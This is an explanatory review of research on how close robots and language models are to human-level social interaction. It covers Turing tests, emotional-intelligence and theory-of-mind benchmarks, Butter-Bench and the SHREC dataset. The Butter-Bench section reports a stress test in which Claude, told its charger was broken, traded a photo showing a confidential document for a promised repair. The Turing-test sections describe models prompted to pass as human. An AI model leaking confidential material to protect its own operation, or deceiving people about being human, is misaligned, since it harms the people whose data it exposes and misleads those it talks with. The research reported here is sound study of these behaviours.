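# How far robots are from human-level social interaction, and why forecasts underestimate the distance

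## What would a robot need to interact with people as people do?

A social robot is a physical robot built to interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture, movement or touch. Well-known examples include Paro, a cuddly robot seal; Jibo, a talking tabletop robot for the home; and Pepper, a humanoid that has worked in shops and hotel lobbies. Engineers, psychologists and designers study these machines in the field of human-robot interaction, which has no agreed definition of a social robot. Henschel, Laban and Cross (2021), in *What Makes a Robot Social?*, report that only a few traits recur across definitions: the robot has a body and at least some autonomy, it communicates and cooperates with people, and people read its behaviour as social.

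A robot seal nearly meets that description without understanding a word, but interacting as people do takes much more. For example, a robot might be in an 84-year-old woman's bedroom one morning as she sits on the edge of the bed and tells it about a phone call with her son. Her voice breaks halfway through a sentence, and she stops. After a moment she says "I'll just get my glasses", stands up too fast, sways, and reaches for the robot's arm. A good human helper would handle all this in under a minute and might not remember it as difficult.

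### Social competence

To interact with people as people do, a robot would need what psychologists call social competence. *The Nature of Social Competence* (1997), a review in the journal *Social Development*, defines this as effectiveness in social interaction, as judged by oneself and by others, and adds that it depends on the context and the goal. Roboticists use a narrower definition that they can apply to video recordings. *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot as socially competent when it picks up social and emotional cues, processes them, and responds as the user expects. The robot commits a social error when it departs from those expectations and so comes across as less competent.

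The narrower version leaves the standard to the user, so anything that lowers the user's expectations makes competence easier to reach. Henschel and colleagues recount that the developers of MiRo, a robot that resembles a puppy or a rabbit, chose an animal's shape partly to avoid disappointing users. Long-term users of the humanoid Pepper expected back-and-forth conversation and were disappointed that it managed only single exchanges, like a smart speaker. So "human-level" has to mean meeting the expectations people have of another person, not those they have of a pet or a gadget.

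A robot can speak fluently and still lack the other skills that social interaction requires. A large language model (LLM) is trained on very large amounts of text, and often images and sound, and can produce language and plan actions. *Interactive Communication* (2025), a review that spans psychology, acoustics and technology, points out that even an accurate language model can feel socially inappropriate if the voice, face, timing or gaze does not suit the moment. An early version of *ELLA* (2026), a home robot that uses generative AI to help young children learn language, had this problem. It replied about ten seconds after the child had spoken, and children talked over it or lost interest. Its designers then reworked the timing.

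It is also easier for a robot to appear sociable than to be sociable. In *Toward sociable robots* (2003), the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal observed that people tend to apply a social model to any machine whose behaviour they cannot easily explain by its mechanism. Designers can use this tendency. *A Survey of Socially Interactive Robots* (Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn, 2002) describes "functionally designed" robots, which only have to look socially intelligent from the outside, and notes that recorded or scripted speech may be enough in some applications. A recorded "I'm sorry to hear that" might be convincing on the first morning, but probably not by the third.

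Likeability questionnaires may be a poor measure of a robot's competence. In *To err is robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) had people answer questions from NAO, a small humanoid, and then build Lego objects on its instructions. The robot worked flawlessly with one group and made eight deliberate errors with the other, half of them breaches of social norms and half technical failures. Participants liked the faulty robot significantly better, and the two groups' ratings of its intelligence did not differ significantly. This was a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person does part of the work that the robot appears to do, so it is evidence of how people react to mistakes but not of what NAO could do alone.

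### What each moment in the bedroom requires

Lee and colleagues sort social behaviour into seven attributes, all of which come up in the bedroom. They adapted the attributes from earlier taxonomies and used them to annotate about 400 videos of people talking with a robot.

When the woman's voice breaks, the robot needs to recognise her *emotion*, including that she is upset about the call and not about a pain in her hip. When she falls silent, it needs to understand *conversational mechanics*, the flow of turns, pauses and interruptions. She may have finished, or she may be collecting herself, and speaking too early makes things worse. The robot also needs to judge her *engagement*, or whether she still wants to talk, and a glance towards the window could mean either. Finally, it needs to track *knowledge state*, which covers what the other person knows or believes and what the robot itself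 knows. It should know who the son is and that it has heard only one side of the story.

Then she mentions her glasses. The robot has to infer her *intention* from the remark: she is about to stand up, and perhaps she would like to drop the subject. What the robot may say about the son depends on *relationships*, since a daughter can say things that a hired helper cannot. Throughout, the robot has to follow the *norms* for being in a room with someone who is crying and still in her nightclothes.

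Language models have made it much easier for robots to infer what a speaker wants. In *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026), an LLM-driven robot carried out the right action in 84 of 90 spoken trials, against 44 of 90 for a system that matched keywords. The difference came from indirect requests and from speakers changing their minds over several turns. The LLM inferred from "I'm thirsty" that the robot should fetch something, while the keyword system failed on every indirect request. But the trials used only nine instructions, ten times each, and every instruction had a correct action. Some social situations may not have one, such as when someone goes looking for her glasses to stop talking about her son.

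The seven attributes leave out physical contact because the robot in the videos was Jibo, which sits on a table, has no arms, and can't be leaned on. A robot in the bedroom would need to handle physical contact and also remember things from one day to the next.

The most detailed sceptic about physical contact is Rodney Brooks, a roboticist with fifty years in artificial intelligence. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) notes that carers of the very old give both passive support, which yields a little as a person leans on it, and active support, such as helping someone out of bed or off a toilet. He wrote that no robot at the time could sense and control forces well enough to do this safely and comfortably. Hardware has since improved. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes new hands with tactile sensing and force control for NEO, a home humanoid from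 the company 1X, but cautions that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Better hands should help a robot hold a wine glass, but they are not enough for supporting a swaying adult, whose weight also strains the robot's arm and trunk and affects its balance.

A robot would also need memory. Suppose the woman told it on Monday that she and her son had quarrelled. Tuesday's call then means something different, and a robot that has forgotten the quarrel will misread the tears. Brooks asks for an agent that knows what should be the same as yesterday and what is likely to have changed. He thinks LLMs will need some form of episodic memory, a record of particular events, beyond the text they are processing. Two decades earlier, Fong and colleagues also saw this need. They noted that a museum guide can treat all visitors alike, but a robot that becomes part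 of someone's life has to treat that person as an individual.

### An older scale of social robots

Roboticists had words for degrees of sociability long before language models. Breazeal defined four classes of social robot, according to how well a robot can support the social model that people apply to it and how complex an interaction it can handle. Fong and colleagues took over her four classes and added three more in their survey, which came out as a Carnegie Mellon technical report in 2002 and, shortened, as a journal article in 2003. Applied to the bedroom, the scale looks like this:

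| Class | Defining feature | In the bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| Socially evocative (Breazeal) | Relies on people's tendency to treat things as human | She feels less alone, whatever the robot does |
| Social interface (Breazeal) | Uses human-like cues, with a shallow model of social cognition behind them | It speaks softly when it detects crying |
| Socially receptive (Breazeal) | Stays socially passive but benefits from interaction, for example by imitation | It learns from a visiting carer how to arrange her pillows |
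| Sociable (Breazeal) | Engages people on its own initiative to satisfy internal social aims | It brings up the son before she does |
| Socially situated (added 2002) | Perceives and reacts to a social environment, and tells people from objects | It turns to her when she stands, and ignores the coat on the chair |
| Socially embedded (added 2002) | Interacts with people and is partly aware of structures such as turn-taking | It waits through her pause |
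| Socially intelligent (added 2002) | Shows aspects of human-style social intelligence, based on deep models of human cognition | It connects the call, the tears and the glasses |

This scale is looser than it seems. The survey offers its three classes as a complement to Breazeal's four, and a robot can tell people from furniture without having any social aims. The top class also requires less than its name suggests. The survey's definition is only "aspects of human style social intelligence", which a popular summary, Robohub's *Understanding social robotics* (2017), changed to human levels of social understanding. A robot could meet the survey's definition and still be a poor substitute for the helper in the bedroom. LLMs are also hard to place on the scale, because it ranks robots partly by their internal workings, such as drives and models of cognition. An LLM can produce the behaviour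 of the upper classes even though nobody built a model of human cognition into it.

None of the seven definitions mentions holding anyone up.

### Situated and embodied machines

Since 1991, Brooks has distinguished situatedness from embodiment. A machine is *situated* if the here and now of the world directly influences its behaviour, so that it does not work from abstract descriptions. It is *embodied* if it has a body, experiences the world directly through it, and gets immediate feedback from its own actions. A machine can have either property without the other, and Brooks gives examples of both cases.

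A running program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers is neither situated nor embodied. Brooks's example of a robot that is embodied but not situated is one that someone throws into the air. Its only sensor measures its own motion, and it moves its limbs to stop itself spinning until a net catches it. A robot that has an expressive face, cameras, microphones and a voice, and answers a person with the right words, tone and expression, is situated but hardly embodied, because it doesn't physically interact with its surroundings. His example of a machine that is both is a warehouse cart made by his own company, Robust.AI. The cart avoids people and vehicles, responds safely when someone grabs it anywhere, and follows a light push on its handle however heavy the load.

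The talking face could do well in the bedroom until the woman stands up. She would then be better off with the cart, which responds properly to a hand on it but can't talk about her son. She needs one robot that can do both. Brooks suspects that the field is heading in a different direction. He argues that current methods of training robots to walk and handle objects ignore forces and inertia or try to cancel them out, which reduces a robot to a merely situated machine. This is an expert's judgment about a whole industry, and he offers no measurement to support it, but it can be checked against how engineers now build robots.

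### How a current robot is put together

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a paper from the group Grid Robotics, sets out a reference design with three layers. The top layer combines a general-purpose model, in practice an LLM that also takes in images, with software that maintains its plans, memory and tools. This layer interprets what the person wants, chooses the next step and checks whether it worked. The middle layer holds skills that the top layer can call on, many of them vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The bottom layer is a fast controller that keeps the robot balanced and its joints within their limits, without waiting for the top layer.

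Google DeepMind builds separate models for the upper two jobs. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, present a model for understanding video and coordinating tools, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents the company's most capable VLA. But a planner can also write code that moves the robot or send targets straight to the bottom layer, as researchers have tried with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that within weeks of Astra's release, general models with suitable software around them matched or beat purpose-trained robot policies on many benchmarks. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) adds that evaluations of Astra showed continuing difficulty with precise and dynamic control.

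In the bedroom, if the speech system passes on only a transcript, the planner never receives the break in the woman's voice. Suppose it does receive her tone, waits, and calls a skill to fetch the glasses when she mentions them. Then she sways and reaches out, and there is no time to deliberate. For such moments the reference design has an event monitor, which tracks the person, the robot and the room at a high rate and can trigger a protective reaction under preset safety rules, such as slowing down or stopping. Stopping makes sense when someone walks into a moving arm, but this woman needs physical support. A frozen arm may give her something to hold, but it will not yield as she leans, and the robot also has to stay upright.

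Sometimes a human controls the robot remotely, in whole or in part. Companies use this practice, called teleoperation, to cover what the software cannot yet do. NEO already sells for about $20,000 and works under the control of an operator in a virtual-reality headset, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, notes that this raises doubts about users' privacy, an understandable concern in a bedroom. Teleoperation also makes it harder to judge the robot's own abilities, because if NEO steadied the woman gracefully, the social competence might be the operator's.

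### Which human?

"Human-level" doesn't specify which human. An average adult would comfort the woman, find the glasses, and catch her arm, perhaps clumsily. A skilled carer would notice that she was about to stand too fast and know where to put a hand. A six-year-old would understand that she was sad and might well fetch the glasses, but could not hold her up. The standard also varies with age. *Social Competence*, an encyclopedia entry on child development, observes that a competent preschooler behaves very differently from a competent adolescent. Helpers can't be ranked on a single scale either, since a robot might one day support her weight better than most adults but understand her less well than the child does. Any test therefore needs a human baseline, the score people get on the same test under the same conditions, and that score depends on which people take it.

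The choice can change a forecast by decades. In 2018, Brooks predicted that a robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks would arrive no earlier than 2028. He expected no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people the way a six-year-old does before 2050.

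## How socially capable are language models without a body?

Brooks's dates apply to robots, which have to see, move and remember. Machines already come much closer to people in writing, and most forecasts of sociable robots start from that written performance. It may show that machines largely have social understanding and now need only a body. Or written tests may favor well-phrased answers and leave out much of what makes dealing with people difficult.

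### Turing's game and his forecast

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room. The man tries to pass for the woman, the woman tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator decides which is which. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In most modern versions, called Turing tests, a computer and a person each try to convince a judge that they are the human.

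In the same paper, Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) points out that this was a prediction, not a pass mark, but people have confused the two. In 2014 the organisers of one event used the 70% figure as the pass mark when they announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed. By 1952 Turing was more cautious, saying in a BBC radio discussion that passing would take at least 100 years.

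No program won Turing's imitation game within the fifty years he had forecast. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, never awarded its silver medal, which required fooling half the judges in the three-player game.

### Language models pass the test

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) changed this, with results first released in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid participants from the research website Prolific. Each judge chatted on a split screen with another participant and a machine, and after at most five minutes chose the one that seemed human. A typical conversation had eight messages.

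Some of the language models received only a short prompt, which told them to convince the judge that they were human and gave some background. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge took it for the human. Random guessing would produce a rate of 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
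|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Turing's forecast required a win rate of 30%. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed that even without the persona, averaging 36% and 38% across the two groups, so the forecast came true about 25 years late. The target was also easy, since ELIZA came within three points of it among the Prolific workers. Some judges took ELIZA for a person because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

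A win rate well above 50% is harder to dismiss. Jones and Bergen argue that a machine cannot achieve it just by seeming plausible, because it has to seem more human than the real person in the other window. But it can still win by matching the judge's idea of a person. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of them. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often cited linguistic style, such as a typing error. The modern Turing test is therefore mainly a test of social behaviour, though judges also treat details of style such as slang as evidence.

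The 15-minute games came later, with 205 new participants, after OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The judges still could not reliably pick out the human. LLaMa's win rate among Prolific workers fell from 65% to 56%, so the extra time may have helped a little, but a drop of that size could be chance.

### Newer tests, and one that a model failed

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, and Jones and Bergen concluded that even strong models could not easily work out for themselves how to seem human. A newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, could. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their experiment to it and asked it to write its own instructions, and it came up with a young Finn who types fast on a phone, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions.

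Thirty-six people judged this character in Finnish in May 2026. They had no time limit, and their games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, with only about five questions each. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had expected the model to fail, because models learn from far less Finnish than English. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could still be about two in three. The software also helped the model by giving it the length of the human's answer.

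The judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 judgments, only 2 of which were correct. They were relying on language, which had been the most reliable clue in earlier studies, where the impostors were people imitating members of another social group.

Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result. They set no time limit either, and 36 of their 37 judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, after about 14 minutes on average. In Turing's original game, which they ran for comparison, only 16 of 37 judges could tell the man from the woman, so the model failed badly by Turing's own standard. But GPT-4-Turbo is an old model, and it was prompted to write formally in at most two sentences, nearly the reverse of the slangy persona that worked elsewhere, so the experiment is weak evidence that more time would let judges identify a current model.

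Most of these judges were talking to strangers, so they had no shared history to test the answers against. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested a system built from ten years of one researcher's private messages, which impersonated that researcher to friends and colleagues. The judges picked the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. In another 10 rounds, the system competed against a friend who was also impersonating the researcher, and the judges preferred the system in 7. Neither result differs significantly from chance.

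This test depends less on shared history than it seems to. Each round had a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, partly to stop people from asking what they had given the researcher for a birthday. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, the *Individual Turing Test*, in which imitations of a person's messages did far better with strangers than with acquaintances, who notice more and can ask about things like what happened last Monday.

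### Tests of emotional intelligence

Psychologists often measure emotional intelligence with multiple-choice questions. In one, a colleague tells you that he has lost his job and that you will take over his projects. He starts to cry, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The five possible responses range from listening until he has calmed down a bit to telling him that the meeting is extremely important.

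In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. Two of the tests cover recognising what someone probably feels, and three cover managing one's own or another person's emotions. The models averaged 81%, against 56% for people, and beat the human average on every test.

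The models only had to choose answers from a list, so good phrasing cannot explain this result. They might have seen some of the questions before, since the items of several tests are available online. But ChatGPT-4 also wrote new tests with 105 scenarios, and human raters found no close match among the original questions for 88% of them. When 467 people took both versions, the new tests were about as difficult as the old ones. This is good evidence that the models have learned a lot about emotions, and it supports the view that they already have social understanding.

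The comparison with people is only rough. The human scores come from older studies of the tests, largely with students. The correct answers come from experts or theories of emotion, which favours anyone familiar with the textbooks. There is also some doubt about what such tests measure. *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5 between different tests of recognising and understanding emotion. These suggest that the tests measure a common skill, but it could partly be vocabulary or general knowledge, both strengths of language models.

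The questions also leave out much of what a helper would have to do. The question about the colleague describes him as very sad and desperate, but nobody would give the robot in the bedroom such a description. Choosing "listen to him" from a list takes a second, while listening to him might take most of the ten minutes.

Models seem less consistent when they keep a conversation going. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) compared nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that those best at perceiving emotions often failed to stay coherently empathetic during an interaction.

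Models do very well at the easier task of writing a single reply. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (2026), most participants tended to rate a model's replies as more empathetic than a human's. This finding fits the sceptical reading best, because participants rated how a message came across and did not have to deal with the results of following the advice or continue the conversation the next day.

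Results from empathy questionnaires are very different. In *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), GPT-4o scored 14 on a measure of affective empathy (sharing other people's feelings), while psychology students averaged about 45. But a model may score low simply because it does not claim to have feelings. The score is weak evidence of whether it can work out what someone else feels.

### Tests of theory of mind

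Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or intends. The standard test is a story about a false belief. Someone puts an object in one place and leaves the room, another person moves it, and the test-taker has to say where the first person will look for it.

Models reached human scores on many such tests some time ago. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison of GPT-4 with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did at least as well on irony, hints and stories about complicated motives. It scored lower than people only on faux pas tests, which require noticing that someone has said the wrong thing.

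Language models can also follow longer chains of belief, such as what Anna thinks Ben believes about Clara's wishes. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026) found that models matched adults at labelling statements about a story true or false. The paper cautions that the result may not carry over to real dialogue or to situations with several participants.

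Models that score well on some belief stories can do poorly on others. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ExploreToM, a program that searches for belief stories that models find difficult. On these stories, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B did only slightly better than chance. The earlier scores therefore overstated how general the ability was, although further training on similar stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

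More recent models still perform unevenly. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on more than 8,000 questions of 46 types and found large differences in performance and persistent weak spots. A model can therefore do well on the famous stories and still have trouble with a less familiar kind of inference.

In all these tests, someone has already written down who saw what, but the robot in the bedroom would have to work that out for itself.

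### Simulated social situations

Researchers have partly moved from testing models with single questions to testing them in role play. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) describes this shift and cites Sotopia, which has models play characters in conversations of several turns and scores them on skills such as reaching their goals, negotiating and showing empathy. A clumsy remark can then affect the rest of the conversation, which a story with one question can't test. But the other characters are usually models too, and they may react more predictably than people do.

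*Can Agents Read the Room?* (2026) tested models in a simulation that either described visual cues in words or required the model to pick them up from visual input. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 98 for staying in character in both conditions. But on one of two measures of managing the interaction, its score fell from 72 with described cues to 34 with visual input. GLM-4.6V, an open model, fell from 47 to 26 on the same measure. On the second measure, both models lost only two or three points.

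When nobody described the scene for them, these models lost much of one skill, but they could still play their parts and mostly reach a similar outcome. Even then, the software helped them take turns by choosing the next speaker from a suggestion made in the previous turn and preventing any character from dominating. In a real group, people have to work out for themselves when to speak, and in live speech they have a fraction of a second to do it.

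### Has social understanding arrived?

*RogueAI* (2026) observes that language models now routinely pass casual imitation games, yet few researchers regard this as robust evidence of intelligence. One reason is that when a judge fails to identify the machine, its answers may really be like a person's, or the judge may have missed the difference.

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) collected written answers to theory-of-mind stories from people and from GPT models, then showed more than 3,800 human judges one of each. The judges were worse at spotting GPT-5's answers than GPT-4's, scoring 0.77 compared with 1.36 on a scale where zero means guessing. But GPT-5's answers still differed from human ones. GPT-5 scored 2.09 when it acted as the judge, and a simple statistical model using features such as length and typing errors could tell its answers from human ones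 about 92% of the time.

This supports the sceptics' claim that a machine's answers can fool people without being equivalent to human ones, but it does not show that GPT-5 misunderstood the stories. The most useful clues were punctuation, repetition and a lack of typing errors, and a careful copy editor's answers might give the same impression.

Segersven and Henttonen defend the value of passing a Turing test. They argue that people normally learn to talk like members of a community by living in it, so calling fluent conversation "mimicry" understates the competence it takes. But they also mention an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which the model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

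The optimistic reading is strongest when someone has already put the situation into words and the task is to choose or write one good response. On such tasks, the models probably know at least as much about emotions and beliefs as an average adult. Most models in these studies are older than GPT-6 Astra, so their scores may understate what is possible now. The optimistic reading is weaker for long-term relationships and for scenes the model has to observe. The tests also barely cover the consequences of mistakes, since a judge who picks the wrong window loses at most a small prize, while the crying colleague would remember a bad response at work the next day.

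## What happens when the same models must act through a robot?

A robot facing the crying colleague would have to notice the tears for itself and respond while he waited. To test how well language models handle these demands, researchers have had them control simple robots and judge recordings of a robot talking with people. Other researchers have measured how people react to a robot that replies late or makes mistakes.

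### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could use a robot to run a household errand, delivering butter to the person who wants it. The robot, a TurtleBot 4, is a low wheeled base with a camera and a laser scanner. It has no arms, so people take the butter off it themselves.

The robot had a simple body so that its failures would be easier to trace to the LLM. In many current robots, an LLM plans and a VLA moves the limbs, which makes it hard to know which model caused a failure. Here, ordinary navigation software did the driving. The LLM only had to pick one action at a time from a short list that included turning, taking a photo, going to a point on the map, sending a message and waiting.

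Sharrock and colleagues tested the errand as a whole and in five separate parts. The robot had to find some packages near the door and work out which one held the butter from a paper bag marked "keep refrigerated". It had to go to the user's location on the map, notice that the user was no longer there, and ask where they were. It also had to wait until the user confirmed taking the butter. The remaining part required it to plan a route in moves of no more than four metres each.

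For the human baseline, three people who did not know the tasks or the layout beforehand controlled the same robot from a web page. They had to look through its camera and choose from the same menu of tools as the models, so their advantage cannot come from better eyes or hands. The table shows how often each model and the people succeeded.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini ER 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Llama 4 Maverick | People |
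|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Identify the butter | 40% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 40% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has gone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait for confirmation | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Plan a route in short legs | 40% | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Whole errand | 40% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
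| Average | 40% | 27% | 37% | 30% | 23% | 7% | 95% |

Social understanding was among the models' weakest areas. In 30 attempts, no model noticed that the user was missing and asked about it. Only 3 of 30 attempts at waiting succeeded. In one failure, Grok 4 told the user the butter had arrived and headed back to its dock six seconds later, before anyone could have answered. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded once, when it told the user it would leave after they had taken the butter and then waited.

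Noticing an absence is only partly a social skill, because the robot also has to reach the right spot and look around, which some models struggled to do. In the butter task, Claude correctly suspected that the butter was in the paper bag and turned to get a better view, but it turned too far, overcorrected, and gave up because it was lost. Another model recognised some stairs as a hazard, drove closer to photograph them as a warning, and fell off the edge.

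Poor vision may also explain an apparent breach of confidentiality. Sharrock and colleagues made Claude believe its charger was broken, and offered to fix it in exchange for a picture of a colleague's laptop. Claude sent the picture, although the screen showed a confidential document. Claude may not have been able to tell what the document was.

Waiting is a better test of social understanding, since the robot has already arrived and only needs to stay there. But one of the three people also failed it, and each model had only five attempts, so a score of 20% is a single success. Grok 4 never waited properly when that was the whole task, yet it twice completed the full errand, which also required a confirmed pickup. The researchers judged Claude's 60% for route planning to be mostly luck, because it kept aiming straight through walls until the robot happened to drift around a corner. The overall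 gap between 40% and 95% is more reliable than any single score in the table.

Training a model specifically for robots did not close the gap. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google trained to reason about physical scenes, scored below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro and was no better at the social tasks.

### Newer models have improved at steering

All the models in Butter-Bench are now at least a year old, and their successors control robots considerably better. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic, tested several generations of models on a range of robots. In one set of tests, the models steered a four-legged robot through eleven tasks, such as searching a walled arena for a red ball or finding the way out of a maze. A separate controller moved the legs, a role similar to that of the navigation software in Butter-Bench.

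The performance of Claude models rose sharply twice, between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 and again between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Both jumps came after the version that Sharrock and colleagues tested. Mythos Preview scored 54 on a scale of 0 to 100. Like earlier models, it still failed at tasks that required a stable memory of a place or a reliable sense of its own position.

A robot running a current model would therefore probably get lost less often on the way to the user. It might also notice more on arrival, because Berman and colleagues found that newer models are better at turning what they see into suitable actions. But none of the eleven tasks involved another person, so better steering is only indirect evidence about whether a robot with a newer model would wait for an answer.

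### Spotting a social mistake

Lee and colleagues tested social perception more directly, using recordings of real conversations. Their SHREC dataset contains 403 videos, about 3,500 minutes, of people with Jibo from three earlier studies. In one study, Jibo ran on ChatGPT and exchanged personal stories with people. In the other two, Jibo coached people in their homes or in student dormitories, using positive psychology exercises such as practising gratitude.

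Three trained students watched the videos and marked moments when the robot did something socially right or wrong. They recorded which of the seven social attributes were involved and explained their reasoning. For each error, they also suggested a better action. They made 10,353 annotations in total. When more than one student marked the same moment, they agreed 91% of the time.

Lee and colleagues then turned the annotations into eight tasks and gave them to 18 models, counting GPT-4o four times because it was tested with different inputs or prompts. The newest model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025. People did the same tasks with the same instructions. The table shows the share of answers that matched the original annotations.

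| Task | Best model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the robot's behaviour competent, an error, or neither? | 32% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 29% | 57% |
| Did the robot make an error? | 55% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 40% | 77% |
| Which social attributes were involved? (all correct) | 4% (GPT-4o) | 1% | 24% |
| Was more than one attribute involved? | 67% (InternVL2-8B) | 48% | 57% |
| What did the user say before the robot's remark? | 66% (GPT-4o) | 55% | 77% |
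| How did the robot reply to the user's remark? | 69% (GPT-4o) | 55% | 87% |
| Why was this an error? | 55% (GPT-4o) | 49% | 63% |
| What should the robot have done instead? | 48% (GPT-4o) | 45% | 54% |

On the first task, no model did better than picking one of the three answers at random, which would score 33%. On the second, the best model did only slightly better than a coin toss. People did much better on both, though 57% is not high. Some of the labels are evidently matters of opinion, and Lee and colleagues warn that norms of conversation differ between cultures.

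In the last two tasks, by contrast, the model is told that the robot has made an error and must pick the reason or the remedy from five options. The best model came within six to eight points of people on these tasks. So these models were fairly good at explaining a social mistake once someone had pointed it out, but very poor at noticing one. A robot needs to notice the mistake first, or it will carry on talking as if nothing had happened.

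Models of a similar generation had beaten people on written tests of emotional intelligence, where the question describes the problem, so the models' age does not fully account for this weakness. Unfamiliarity with the annotators' standards explains part of the gap. After GPT-4o saw a few worked examples, its score for explaining errors rose from 39% to 55%. But its score for detecting them fell from 50% to 40%, so examples alone did not teach it what to look for. The people who provided the baseline may also have had an advantage, since they were annotators and could have known the labelling scheme well.

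Another cause is the models' input. Most worked from a transcript, which leaves out tone of voice, with or without up to 15 still images. The images barely helped, with GPT-4o scoring within three points of its text-only result on every task. Lee and colleagues sampled the videos at one frame a second, the rate at which most such models process video, so a pause or a glance can begin and end between two frames. Yet the annotators marked conversational mechanics more often than any other attribute, so the models lacked much of the evidence for the most common kind of event. Lee and colleagues plan to release a version with 15 frames a second, which should help to show how much of the gap comes from the input rather than the models' judgment.

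### Holding a conversation face to face

A model that speaks through a robot must respond quickly, unlike one that judges recordings. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Social Reasoning to Embodied Interaction*, built a system for Sophia, a humanoid with a movable mechanical face. The system listens, watches through a camera and remembers earlier remarks. It can start a conversation unprompted, and it accompanies its speech with facial expressions and gestures from a library of 37 poses.

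Twenty people who had never met the robot followed a script with it but could add their own follow-up questions. They rated the overall quality of the interaction at 4.38 out of 5. Cheng and colleagues then switched off one ability at a time, without telling the participants which. Without the camera, the rating for appropriate replies fell from 4.34 to 2.90. Without the memory, the rating for continuity fell from 4.25 to 3.29, and without the ability to take the initiative, engagement fell from 4.31 to 3.12.

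This is some of the better evidence that the gap is closing. Vision added little in SHREC, but here it clearly improved the conversation, and so did the memory that Brooks says robots will need. The scripts favoured both abilities, though. In one scene Sophia had to remember whose bag was whose, and in another it helped someone tidy a desk. No participant rated a human partner in the same scenes, so we can't tell from its 4.38 rating how close Sophia came to one, and people may have expected less of a robot.

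Sophia also took an average of 5.2 seconds to start replying after the user had stopped speaking. It spent about 3.3 seconds working out what to say, and most of the rest producing the voice and facial movements. The delay was down from 13.9 seconds when the system prepared the whole voice track before starting on the face. It is still about half the delay that made children talk over ELLA, and far longer than the fraction of a second that usually separates turns between people. The participants' high ratings suggest that adults following a script will tolerate the wait, but someone who has just stopped mid-sentence, close to tears, might not.

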